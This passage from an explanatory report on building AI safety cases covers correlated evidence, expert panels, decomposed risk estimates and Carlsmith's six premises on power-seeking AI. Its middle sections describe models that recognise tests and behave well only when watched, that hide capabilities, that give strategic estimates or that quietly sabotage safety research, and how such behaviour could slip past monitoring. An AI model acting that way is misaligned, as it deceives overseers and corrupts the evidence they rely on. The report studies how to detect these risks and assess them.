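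But the second line can also do harm. With a different set of inputs, the confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands is as follows.

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Verification succeeds | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each result is reassuring on its own, but adding a successful verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90. A program can pass verification because it is perfect or because the specification is wrong. In this example, the assessor gives the program only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, and an imperfect program has almost no chance of passing against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program passes against an incorrect one. Success is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the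 probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. In nearly all of those cases the oracle is wrong too, so the clean test record is not evidence that the program works correctly.

Failure-free testing can lower confidence even without a second line. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because such a long run also suggests that the test oracle misses failures.

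Littlewood and Wright found these examples through a numerical search for surprising cases. They doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in them, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct, and they take no position on whether the problem arises in practice. They found no case in which adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. The examples prove only that more supporting evidence can lower confidence when the evidence depends on an untested assumption.

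The remedy is to test the assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby give a small network of this kind with invented probabilities, in which an oracle that nobody has checked is the weak point. Their printed inputs imply that an incorrect program passes its tests 14 per cent of the time, and that the oracle is faulty in about three quarters of those cases. If engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the figure falls to about 8 per cent. (Bloomfield and Rushby report 33 and 13 per cent, but their inputs cannot produce the 33, since they give an incorrect program at most a 30 per cent chance of passing.)

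### How many experts a panel is worth

Experts who read the same papers and trained in the same field tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The upper limit on that smaller number is often "remarkably low".

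The simplest case has n experts whose errors average zero, follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ², and have the same correlation r between every pair. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) uses these assumptions too. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

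m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the formula that reduced nine AI judges to about 2.2.

| Experts on the panel | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, half of the variance in each expert's error comes from a source they all share. Averaging their estimates reduces the other half but not the shared half. Five such experts therefore count as about 1.7 independent experts, and no number of them counts as more than two.

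*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit, 1/r, for experts who give probabilities. Suppose the starting odds on a claim are even and five experts each arrive at 4 to 1. If the experts are independent, their ratios can be multiplied, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. At r = 0.5, the exponent is 1.67 instead of 5, and the combined odds are about 10 to 1.

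As with the nine judges, the chance that everyone is wrong has to be calculated separately. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers that are each right 70 per cent of the time. When all 14 are wrong, the user sees a unanimous panel, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors were independent, this would happen on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores that decide whether each adviser is right, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 66.

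Experts may also be dependent because they share information, the case that *Combining Overlapping Information* examines. If two experts have each seen 100 test results, and 60 of those are the same, together they have seen 140 results, not 200. The average of their conclusions is only as informative as about 125 results, because it gives each shared result twice the weight of an unshared one. The analyst would do better to ask for the test results and combine them directly.

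Discussion among experts has a similar effect. Suppose three experts have independent errors, but two of them average their own estimates with the first expert's before reporting. When the analyst averages the three reports, the first expert's estimate gets two thirds of the weight, and the result is only as accurate as the average of two independent experts. *Combining Combined Forecasts* studies networks of experts who share estimates in this way. An analyst can avoid the loss by recording each expert's estimate before the discussion starts.

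### One evaluation in two parts of a safety case

AI developers have few good evaluations and many claims to support, so the same result is likely to appear more than once in a safety case. A developer might cite a risk model whose probabilities come from benchmark scores, as in the method of Murray and colleagues, and also cite the same benchmark as direct evidence that its system lacks a dangerous skill. The case then seems to have two lines of support, an inability argument and a low risk estimate, but both depend on one evaluation.

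Suppose each of the two lines leaves 10 per cent doubt, and 8 of those 10 percentage points come from the chance that the evaluation missed the skill. Multiplying the two doubts gives a combined doubt of 1 per cent, but the correct figure is just over 8 per cent, because a missed skill makes both lines fail.

An analyst can also count the same result twice when multiplying probabilities within a single estimate. Suppose the analyst multiplies the chance that a model has a skill by the chance that an attack using that skill succeeds, and a low test score has lowered the first factor to 0.05. The second factor should assume that the model has the skill, and might then be 0.2, for a risk of 0.01. If the analyst also uses the low score to lower the second factor, to 0.01, the estimated risk is 0.0005, which is 20 times too small.

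Using an evaluation twice can also make a system look less safe than it is. If a safety case needs two claims to be true, and a single test gives 90 per cent confidence in each, multiplying gives 81 per cent confidence that both are true. But if both claims are false only when the test is wrong, the correct figure is 90 per cent.

### Models that recognise tests

Some errors can affect the whole body of evidence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. If a model has this ability and behaves better in tests than in real use, every behavioural result is misleading in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts raised evaluation awareness as a concern about using benchmark data in risk models, along with deliberate gaming and tests that have become too easy.

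A chatbot that recognises tests creates the same problem as Littlewood and Wright's faulty oracle. In a hypothetical example, an assessor considers three possibilities before testing a chatbot with harmful requests. The chatbot may practically never comply, it may comply once in 1,000 requests, or it may recognise tests, behave perfectly in them and comply freely in real use.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 1,000 refusals in a row | After 10,000 |
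|---|---|---|---|
| Practically never complies | 5% | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| Complies once in 1,000 | 94% | 85.2% | 0.1% |
| Recognises tests | 1% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

If the assessor would accept either of the first two kinds of chatbot, confidence that this one is acceptable starts at 99 per cent and falls to 83 per cent after 10,000 perfect results. It falls because the tests have ruled out the ordinary chatbot but cannot distinguish an excellent one from one that recognises tests. Dividing the 10,000 requests among ten teams would not change this, since every team would also see only perfect results.

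To tell the two remaining possibilities apart, the assessor needs evidence that does not depend on how the chatbot behaves in tests. Monitoring real use might provide this. If monitoring would expose a badly behaved chatbot nine times in ten and finds nothing, the chance that this one recognises tests falls from 17 to 2 per cent. That calculation assumes the chatbot cannot also recognise and avoid the monitoring.

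Evaluation awareness may also distort evidence about capability, if a model hides its skills when it detects a test. An inability argument and a set of behavioural tests would then fail for the same reason, even though only the tests are meant to show what the model chooses to do. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model could treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction and act out a crime that it would refuse to help with in a real situation.

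### Language models as experts

Few people understand both AI and a subject such as the economics of ransomware, so researchers have begun to ask language models for estimates instead. Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to supply the confidence figures at the base of a safety case. In a Delphi process, experts give estimates, learn what the others think and revise. They value the method mainly because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a panel can make the same mistake every time, so repeatable results aren't necessarily accurate.

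Validation results are mixed. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that some simulated experts' risk estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. A high correlation is good evidence that the models rank risks in the right order, but little evidence that their estimates are the right size. If humans put three risks at 2, 5 and 20 per cent and a model puts them at 0.2, 0.5 and 2 per cent, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate from the model is ten times lower. Gaps of that size occurred between the human and simulated experts in the ransomware scenario.

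Other studies that Jackson and colleagues review support the same conclusion. Quarks and colleagues found that language models' estimates of cyber risk were coherent and plausible in direction, but nobody has yet shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. Selby and colleagues found that the models favoured situations well covered in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers. AutoElicit, which uses language models to generate starting probabilities, has worked on tasks such as clinical classification, where the questions are much better defined than in AI risk. Comparing the models' estimates with those of human experts is a limited test, because groups of human experts also disagree with each other.

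When one model plays several expert roles, its answers are not independent. If the errors of ten such personas have a correlation of 0.9, the panel provides as much information as 1.1 independent experts. All ten personas share the same training data, which may end before the system under assessment existed, so they may all underestimate what current AI can do. Delphi feedback can bring their answers closer together without adding any information.

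Jackson and colleagues also raise the objection that this is circular, because the simulated experts come from the same kind of model as the system they help assess. Any blind spot common to such models could affect the system's behaviour, the grading of its tests and the estimate of its risk. The problem could get worse as models become more capable and better at recognising that they are taking part in an evaluation, because they might then give strategic estimates. Human experts at least do not share an architecture with the system.

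This is a good reason not to rely on language models alone for an estimate, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether. Jackson and colleagues do not exclude them, because human experts are scarce. They favour combining automated estimates with human oversight and checking both against outside data. The experts should commit to their own figures before seeing the model's if their estimates are to count as separate evidence.

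AI systems increasingly help produce the other evidence in a safety case by writing test prompts, running experiments and grading answers. A model that did worse work on safety research without disclosing it would weaken every piece of evidence it helped produce, so an assessor should be able to identify which pieces those are.

Tracing means recording which prompts, graders, models and experts each item of evidence depends on. The assessor can then take each of these in turn, suppose it is wrong, remove every item that depends on it and see how much support remains. If a claim has six supporting items and the same AI grader marked four of them, a fault in that grader would leave two items supporting the claim.

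## Decomposed judgments that experts do not accept

Analysts often split a hard question into easier ones, ask an expert those, and compute the answer from the replies. The expert sometimes rejects the result. Suppose an analyst asks a security expert how likely it is that criminals will use a certain AI model to black out a city within a year. The expert puts the chance of a serious attempt at 0.3, the chance that the model gives useful help at 0.2, the chance that monitoring fails to stop the criminals at 0.2, and the chance that the attack then works at 0.1. The product is 0.0012, or about one in 830. The expert objects that the risk is more like one in 100.

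At least one of the two figures is wrong. The four steps may leave out some ways a blackout could happen. The expert may have answered conditional questions as if they were unconditional. Splitting the question may have changed the answers. Or the one in 100 may have been a poor judgment. If the developer's limit is one in 200, the model passes on one figure and fails on the other, so the analyst needs to find out which explanation applies.

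### Routes that the parts leave out

The expert might be thinking of criminals who steal a copy of the model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The four steps cover only attacks through the developer's service. If theft adds 0.004, the total rises to 0.0052 and the model narrowly fails.

People rarely notice how much a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which the same three researchers showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers warned them that the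 named categories probably did not cover everything.

Anyone who saw a shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into "other". The experimenters used the answers of people who saw the full tree to work out how large "other" should have been. They later repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience.

| Group | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been in the short tree | What people gave it |
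|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second short tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, first short tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better, giving "other" about half of what they should have, while the students gave it roughly a third, but only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

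In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start for any reason. A short list of scenarios can therefore lower an expert's overall estimate as well as the estimate for the "other" category. The expert may then accept a total that is too low, because the list has influenced both numbers. The blackout expert's objection suggests that the one in 100 estimate came from something missing from the analyst's list.

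The experiment used other people's judgments as its benchmark rather than a count of real breakdowns, so it does not show that the full tree was right. A longer list can also lead people to overestimate how likely the listed causes are.

### Conditional questions answered as unconditional

As in the hospital example, each step after the first has to be conditional on the earlier ones. If the form asked only "How often does monitoring fail?", the expert may have answered 0.2 for users in general, not for a serious group that has already got useful help from the model. If asked again with that condition stated, the expert might answer like this.

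| Step | First answer | Answer given that the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A serious attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The model gives useful help | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Monitoring fails | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The attack works | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.009 |

The second product is close to one in 100, so in this version the expert's overall judgment was consistent and the error came from the questions.

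Experts confuse related probabilities. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, cite a 1982 review of the medical literature on X-ray diagnosis of breast cancer. The review found that physicians misunderstood how the overall probability of cancer relates to the probability of a positive test in someone who has it. Clear wording may not prevent this. Fox and Levav, in *Partition-Edit-Count*, found that people's answers to conditional probability problems shifted with irrelevant information, small changes in wording, and how the problem grouped the events.

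Making the condition concrete probably helps. Before asking about monitoring, the analyst can ask the expert to describe who has got past the model's refusals, what they know, and how they did it. If these people differ from the typical user the expert had in mind the first time, the first answer was probably unconditional.

### How splitting changes the answers

Even someone who leaves nothing out and understands every condition may give different totals for the same event, depending on how the analyst divides it. Psychologists have studied this explanation more than the others.

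In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that s(A) is usually smaller than s(A₁) + s(A₂), because naming the two ways brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "the developer loses control of its model" has support 1 and "it keeps control" has support 9, which gives loss of control a probability of 1 / 10, or 10 per cent. If the analyst splits loss of control into three kinds that each have support 0.5, its total support rises to 1.5 and its probability to 1.5 / 10.5, or 14 per cent, even though nothing about the model has changed.

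*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. 59 hospital physicians read a short case about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The second group gave the same possibilities, now split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69 per cent. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

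In a second test, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living one to ten years, and living longer than ten. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent. These outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so the estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 164. Similarly, if an analyst gives each scenario to a different specialist and adds the results, the sum can be too high even when no event belongs to two scenarios.

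The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78 per cent, and other students put his chance of dying there at 21 per cent, for a total of 99 per cent. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the possibilities a question specifies, rather than the one it asks them to evaluate.

At most part of the effect comes from respondents taking the list as a hint from the experimenter, because the effect also appeared when people knew that chance had picked the outcome they were judging.

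Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They argue that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed category, such as 20 per cent each for five categories, then adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies, and it was weaker where people knew more about the subject.

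Several of the numbers appear in a review by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*. Members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field is this kind of estimation, judged how many members their society would have in five years. Half were given "more than 1,000" as one of five categories, and they assigned it a median probability of 12 per cent. The other half were given that range split into four of the five categories, which totalled 27 per cent. MBA students judged where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, they gave a 25 per cent chance of closing at 4,000 or below when that range was one of four categories, and 75 per cent when it was split into three of the four. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25 and 50 per cent.

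Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this type, a weighted mix of the evidence and the equal starting shares. In its simplest form, with p for what the person would believe without the distortion and λ for the weight on equal shares,

judged probability = λ × (share of the categories) + (1 − λ) × p

The decision analysts' two medians fit λ = 0.25 and p of about 9 per cent. The value of λ is 0.5 for NASDAQ and 1 for the Jakarta index, so the answers about the Jakarta index contained no information about it.

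This matters for the capability bands in an AI risk model. Suppose an expert really thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model belongs in the top band of four, and has the decision analysts' λ of 0.25. The expert will answer 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 8 per cent. If the questionnaire's designer divides the top band into three, making six bands, the answers for those three will add up to 14 per cent, so asking for more detail about extreme capability can nearly double its estimated probability.

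Yes-or-no questions have two categories, so the pull is toward 50 per cent. In a chain of six steps, this can raise or lower the product. If the expert believes each step has a probability of 0.95, the pull lowers each answer to about 0.84, and the product falls from 74 to 35 per cent. If the expert believes each probability is 0.1, the pull raises each answer to 0.2, and the product rises from one in a million to 64 in a million.

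The two explanations differ on whether describing a single category in more detail raises the probability people assign to it. Support theory implies that it usually should. Fox and Clemen found that listing a category's obvious members on one line, such as the names of leading business schools, did not raise its probability, but giving each member its own line did. An analyst who wants to remind experts of forgotten routes might therefore list them inside one category, which seems less likely to distort the estimates than asking about each separately.

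The strength of the effect is uncertain. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, assesses Ding and Feldman's replication, with 603 American participants, of experiments by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Most of the effects appeared again but were smaller than in the original experiments, and two could not be distinguished from zero. In one of the original experiments, students gave a median probability of 30 per cent when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and 15 per cent when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, yes or no, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

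### When the overall judgment is wrong

The expert's estimate of one in 100 was also an answer to a question, and a different question might have produced a different number. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups of people estimated how deadly heart attacks are. The average estimates, converted to deaths per 100,000 people afflicted, were as follows.

| Question | Implied deaths per 100,000 |
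|---|---|
| How many of every 100,000 people afflicted die? | 13,011 |
| This many people had one; how many died? | 3,666 |
| For each person who died, how many survived? | 131 |
| This many people died; how many survived? | 27,477 |
| Actual figure | 16,250 |

All four questions ask directly for the overall rate, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 200. High confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In another of these experiments, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73 per cent of the time.

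An expert who rejects an implied total may therefore be defending an overall estimate based on little evidence, perhaps one shaped by a recent incident or by what colleagues usually say. The analyst can test that estimate by working out what else it implies. If 20 comparable AI models are in use and each has a one in 100 chance of helping to cause a blackout in a year, such blackouts should occur about once every five years. An expert who finds that rate absurd has a reason to lower the overall estimate.

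### Six premises about AI catastrophe

The best-known decomposed estimate in AI safety is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically become feasible | 65% |
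| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Like the blackout expert, he ended up with a total about twice what the published figures in his own decomposition imply.

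The report's reviewers used the same premises and got very different totals. David Thorstad's was 0.00002 per cent and Nate Soares's was more than 77 per cent, almost four million times as high. Any average of such numbers depends mostly on the method of averaging.

Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objected to the structure. If catastrophe is presented as the last of many steps, readers can lower the estimate at each step, and the product is low even when every answer looks reasonable. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If someone lists four such things and gives each a probability of 0.6, the chance that all four go right is 13 per cent, which implies a risk of 87 per cent. A person could find each of these answers as reasonable as Carlsmith's and conclude that catastrophe is likely.

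Soares's objection is about how people estimate the probabilities, not about the chain rule. If the answers are properly conditional, the number of premises does not bias the total, and Soares's own figures show that six premises can yield a high one. A pull toward 50 per cent would lower the total, as Soares describes, for anyone who privately thinks each premise very likely, but would raise it for a sceptic like Thorstad.

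The product also leaves out catastrophes in which any of the six premises fails. For example, a developer might deploy a dangerous system even if a safe one were no harder to build. An expert who assigns some probability to catastrophe by that route should expect the overall risk to exceed the product.

### One survey, two averages

In 2022 an entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, adapted Carlsmith's premises and surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk about them. Fourteen of the respondents considered themselves experts to some degree. On average, the respondents' direct estimates of the risk roughly matched the products of their answers about the premises, so people do not always reject the totals that decomposition produces. These respondents may already have known Carlsmith's argument, which would make their direct estimates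 more likely to match the products.

The questionnaire was flawed because respondents understood "alignment" differently and the questions did not say whether to allow for something else wiping out humanity first. But it did show where people disagreed. The self-described experts thought there was about a three in four chance that humanity would fail to correct a misbehaving AI that had acquired substantial resources, whereas the others put the chance at about one in two. That difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the groups' overall risk estimates, and a direct question about the overall risk would not have revealed it.

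The entrant then simulated many possible worlds by drawing an answer for each premise at random from the 42 respondents. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was 9.65 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds, which the entrant used for the headline figure, was about 1.6 per cent. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 per cent. The entrant concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

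The choice of average and how the answers are sampled raise separate problems. Suppose half of all respondents assign 0.2 to each of six premises and the other half assign 0.8.

| | Keeping each respondent's answers together | Drawing each answer separately |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risk | 13.1% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of the risk | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of cases with risk below 3% | 50% | 89% |

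Someone who thinks AI is hard to align will usually also think it is hard to stop. Sampling the answers separately breaks this link, which the cyber risk models described earlier preserve by sampling one expert at a time. In this example, separate sampling cuts the arithmetic mean to about an eighth and makes low-risk worlds look much more common, but it does not change the geometric mean. The objection therefore weakens the essay's claim about how many worlds are low-risk more than it weakens the 1.6 per cent estimate.

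The 1.6 per cent has a different problem. If an assessor thinks the 0.2 group and the 0.8 group are equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 13.1 per cent. A geometric mean can sensibly summarise a set of opinions, because it reduces the influence of a single extremely high answer. But a calculation of expected harm needs the probability that follows from treating each opinion as possibly correct, which the geometric mean does not give.

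### Tasks and occupations

Forecasts about automation show the same kind of gap across a much larger group. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

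An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The second date should therefore not be 69 years later than the first. In the previous year's survey, the gap was 104 years, from 2060 to 2164.

The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no single researcher contradicted themselves, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from who answered. Before the final question, the occupations group gave dates for particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind and led them to give a later overall date. If so, considering the parts changed the overall estimate. Grace and colleagues also mention that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major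 disruption. They could not tell what caused the gap. A risk model's output would depend on which date it used, and the researchers might well have revised one of the dates if someone had shown them both.

### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Decomposition makes judgments more consistent. Most people can work out the chance of drawing an ace from a pack of cards, and the chance of a second ace after the first, but few can guess that the chance of both is 0.0045. The analyst can remove that kind of error by doing the multiplication.

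Consistent judgments can still be wrong. Wright and colleagues report a 1988 study in which forecasters gave probabilities for simple events and for combinations of them. The researchers also computed the combined probabilities from the simple ones, and the results were no better calibrated than the forecasters' direct judgments. (Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time.) The more consistent forecasters were not better calibrated either, and a 1994 study also found no link between consistency and calibration.

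One reason is that multiplying estimates can magnify a bias. If an expert's estimate for each of five steps is 20 per cent too low, the product is 67 per cent too low. Another possible reason, suggested by Wright and colleagues, is that the experimenters divided the problem in a way that didn't match how the forecasters thought about it, so the parts were no easier to judge than the whole.

The evidence is better for estimates of quantities. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made the other estimates worse. The risk of an AI catastrophe seems to be both extreme and uncertain, which favours splitting it. But those experiments used quantities with known answers, and decomposition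 presumably helped because people knew more about the parts than about the whole. That is plausible for how often a monitoring system misses an attack, but much less so for whether a misaligned system would permanently disempower humanity, which is about as poorly understood as the total risk.

Direct judgments can also be very good. American weather forecasters' subjective probabilities have beaten the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather. These forecasters get detailed feedback and a lot of practice. Nobody gets feedback on AI catastrophes. Wright and colleagues conclude that where experts cannot learn from outcomes and no outside standard exists, the analyst can only make sure that the judgments are coherent.

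### Asking for the final risk directly

Analysts disagree about whether to ask experts for the total at all. Those who want only the parts argue that nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a single overall number, and that an expert who has already stated one may adjust the parts to fit it. When a new test result comes in, the analyst can revise the part it concerns, whereas a direct estimate has to be made again. The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues compute the total from the parts.

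A direct estimate can include routes that nobody put on the list, and without one an expert has no chance to object to the combined figure. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three forecasters with very strong records. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that estimate most. Eight skilled forecasters later estimated the chance of each event and the risk of extinction with and without it.

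In this method the parts explain the total instead of generating it, and they can still expose a contradiction. The average estimate among the specialists was 17 per cent. Suppose that someone who holds this view thinks a certain warning event has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would double the risk to 34 per cent. The risk without the event then has to be

(0.17 − 0.2 × 0.34) / 0.8 ≈ 0.13

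If the person insists that the risk without the event would still be 17 per cent, the answers are inconsistent. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that the questions were unusually hard because they required quick answers about low probabilities and distant dates.

Reactor analysts found a compromise between the two positions. For NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, the NRC needed probabilities for events that had never occurred, such as a containment building failing in a particular way during a meltdown. The organisers trained the experts in probability and showed them examples of how to split each question. The experts then worked out their own ways of splitting it and presented these to one another at a later meeting. Each expert then gave probabilities in a separate interview, and the analysts combined the results with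 equal weights.

The organisers allowed this freedom because the experts understood the physics in different ways. One might reason from computer simulations and another from experiments. Requiring everyone to use the same breakdown would have forced some experts to estimate quantities they never used, and would have built one team's assumptions into every answer. Wright and colleagues similarly advise analysts to encourage experts to divide a problem however they prefer, or to judge the combined probability directly if that feels more natural.

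If one expert divides an estimate into four steps and another uses seven, the analyst can compare their totals but cannot see at which step they disagree. AI risk modellers who want to connect each step to a benchmark therefore need a common set of steps, but they could still let experts propose changes to it before asking them for any numbers.

It seems best to ask experts for both the total risk and its parts, because each can expose errors in the other. An analyst can test how much the order matters by having half the panel give the total first and the other half give the parts first. An expert's total and parts are not separate evidence, since both come from the same knowledge.

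### Reconciling the two answers

After the expert has estimated both the overall risk and its parts, the analyst shows them the total that the parts imply and invites them to revise any of the estimates. The blackout expert might add the theft route, raise the figure for monitoring or lower the direct estimate of one in 100. The expert should give a reason for each change, because they can always make the numbers agree by altering whichever one is easiest to change.

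Sometimes the expert checks everything and still believes both figures. Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown addressed this case in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979). They treated inconsistent answers as measurements with errors, much as a surveyor treats the angles of a triangle that do not add up to 180 degrees. One version of their approach assumes that the expert has coherent underlying beliefs, which the stated answers report imperfectly. In another, an outside investigator uses the answers as data about the event itself. Under either version, the more reliable an answer is, the less it should change.

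A simple calculation along these lines uses logarithms, because the parts multiply. Let d be the direct estimate, t the total implied by the parts, and v_d and v_t the variances of the errors in their logarithms. If the errors are independent, the reconciled estimate R is

log R = (log d / v_d + log t / v_t) / (1 / v_d + 1 / v_t)

Suppose the expert thinks the direct estimate of 0.01 could easily be off by a factor of three, and each of the four parts by a factor of two. If we treat these factors as standard deviations, the variances in base-10 logarithms are about 0.23 for the direct estimate and 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 for the implied total of 0.0012. The reconciled estimate is about 0.0044. Each part has to rise by 38 per cent to match it, so the chance that monitoring fails rises from 0.2 to about 0.28.

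This result assumes that the expert's errors on the four steps are independent, but an expert who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them. If the errors are fully shared, the variance of the implied total is four times as large, about 1.45, and the reconciled estimate rises to about 0.0075. The developer's limit is one in 200, or 0.005, so the model passes if the errors are independent and fails if they are fully shared.

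The formula is therefore most useful for proposing a value that an expert can accept or reject. If an expert doesn't believe the 0.28 it gives for monitoring, the disagreement must come from another part of the calculation. Forcing agreement would hide that the expert holds two incompatible views.

The safety case should include any remaining gap, both original answers, the revised answers and the reasons for each change. If it gave only 0.0044, readers would take that for a settled judgment just inside the limit, without knowing that the expert's two answers were 0.0012 and 0.01 and that nobody could explain the difference. That unexplained difference is good reason to doubt that the model meets the limit.

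## Calculating and reporting a total when the dependence is uncertain

An analyst may know how often each safeguard fails but not how the failures are related. If the three safeguards that each fail 5.9 per cent of the time are independent, all three fail together 0.02 per cent of the time. If they all weaken when capability is high, as in the earlier capability model, they fail together 1.25 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows nothing about their dependence can say only that the joint failure rate lies between the Fréchet bounds of 0 and 5.9 per cent. Several tools can narrow that range, and they require different information.

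### A network with a shared parent

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on its "parents", the quantities whose arrows point to it. In the capability model, the capability level is the parent of all three safeguards. Capability is high with probability 0.1. Each safeguard's table lists a failure probability of 0.01 if capability is low and 0.5 if it is high.

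When there are many safeguards, a shared parent greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A network with capability as the only shared parent needs 21 numbers to describe how ten safeguards fail together, compared with 1,023 for a full description that gives a probability for every combination.

The network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out arrows, and every missing arrow is an assumption of conditional independence. Suppose that, when capability is high, half the attackers know a technique that works against all three safeguards. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.8 against these attackers and 0.2 against the others. The average is still 0.5, so tests of single safeguards would give the same results, but the chance that all three fail rises from 1.25 to 2.6 per cent. The analyst can add knowledge of the technique as a second parent of each safeguard, but every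 added parent with two possible values doubles the size of each safeguard's table.

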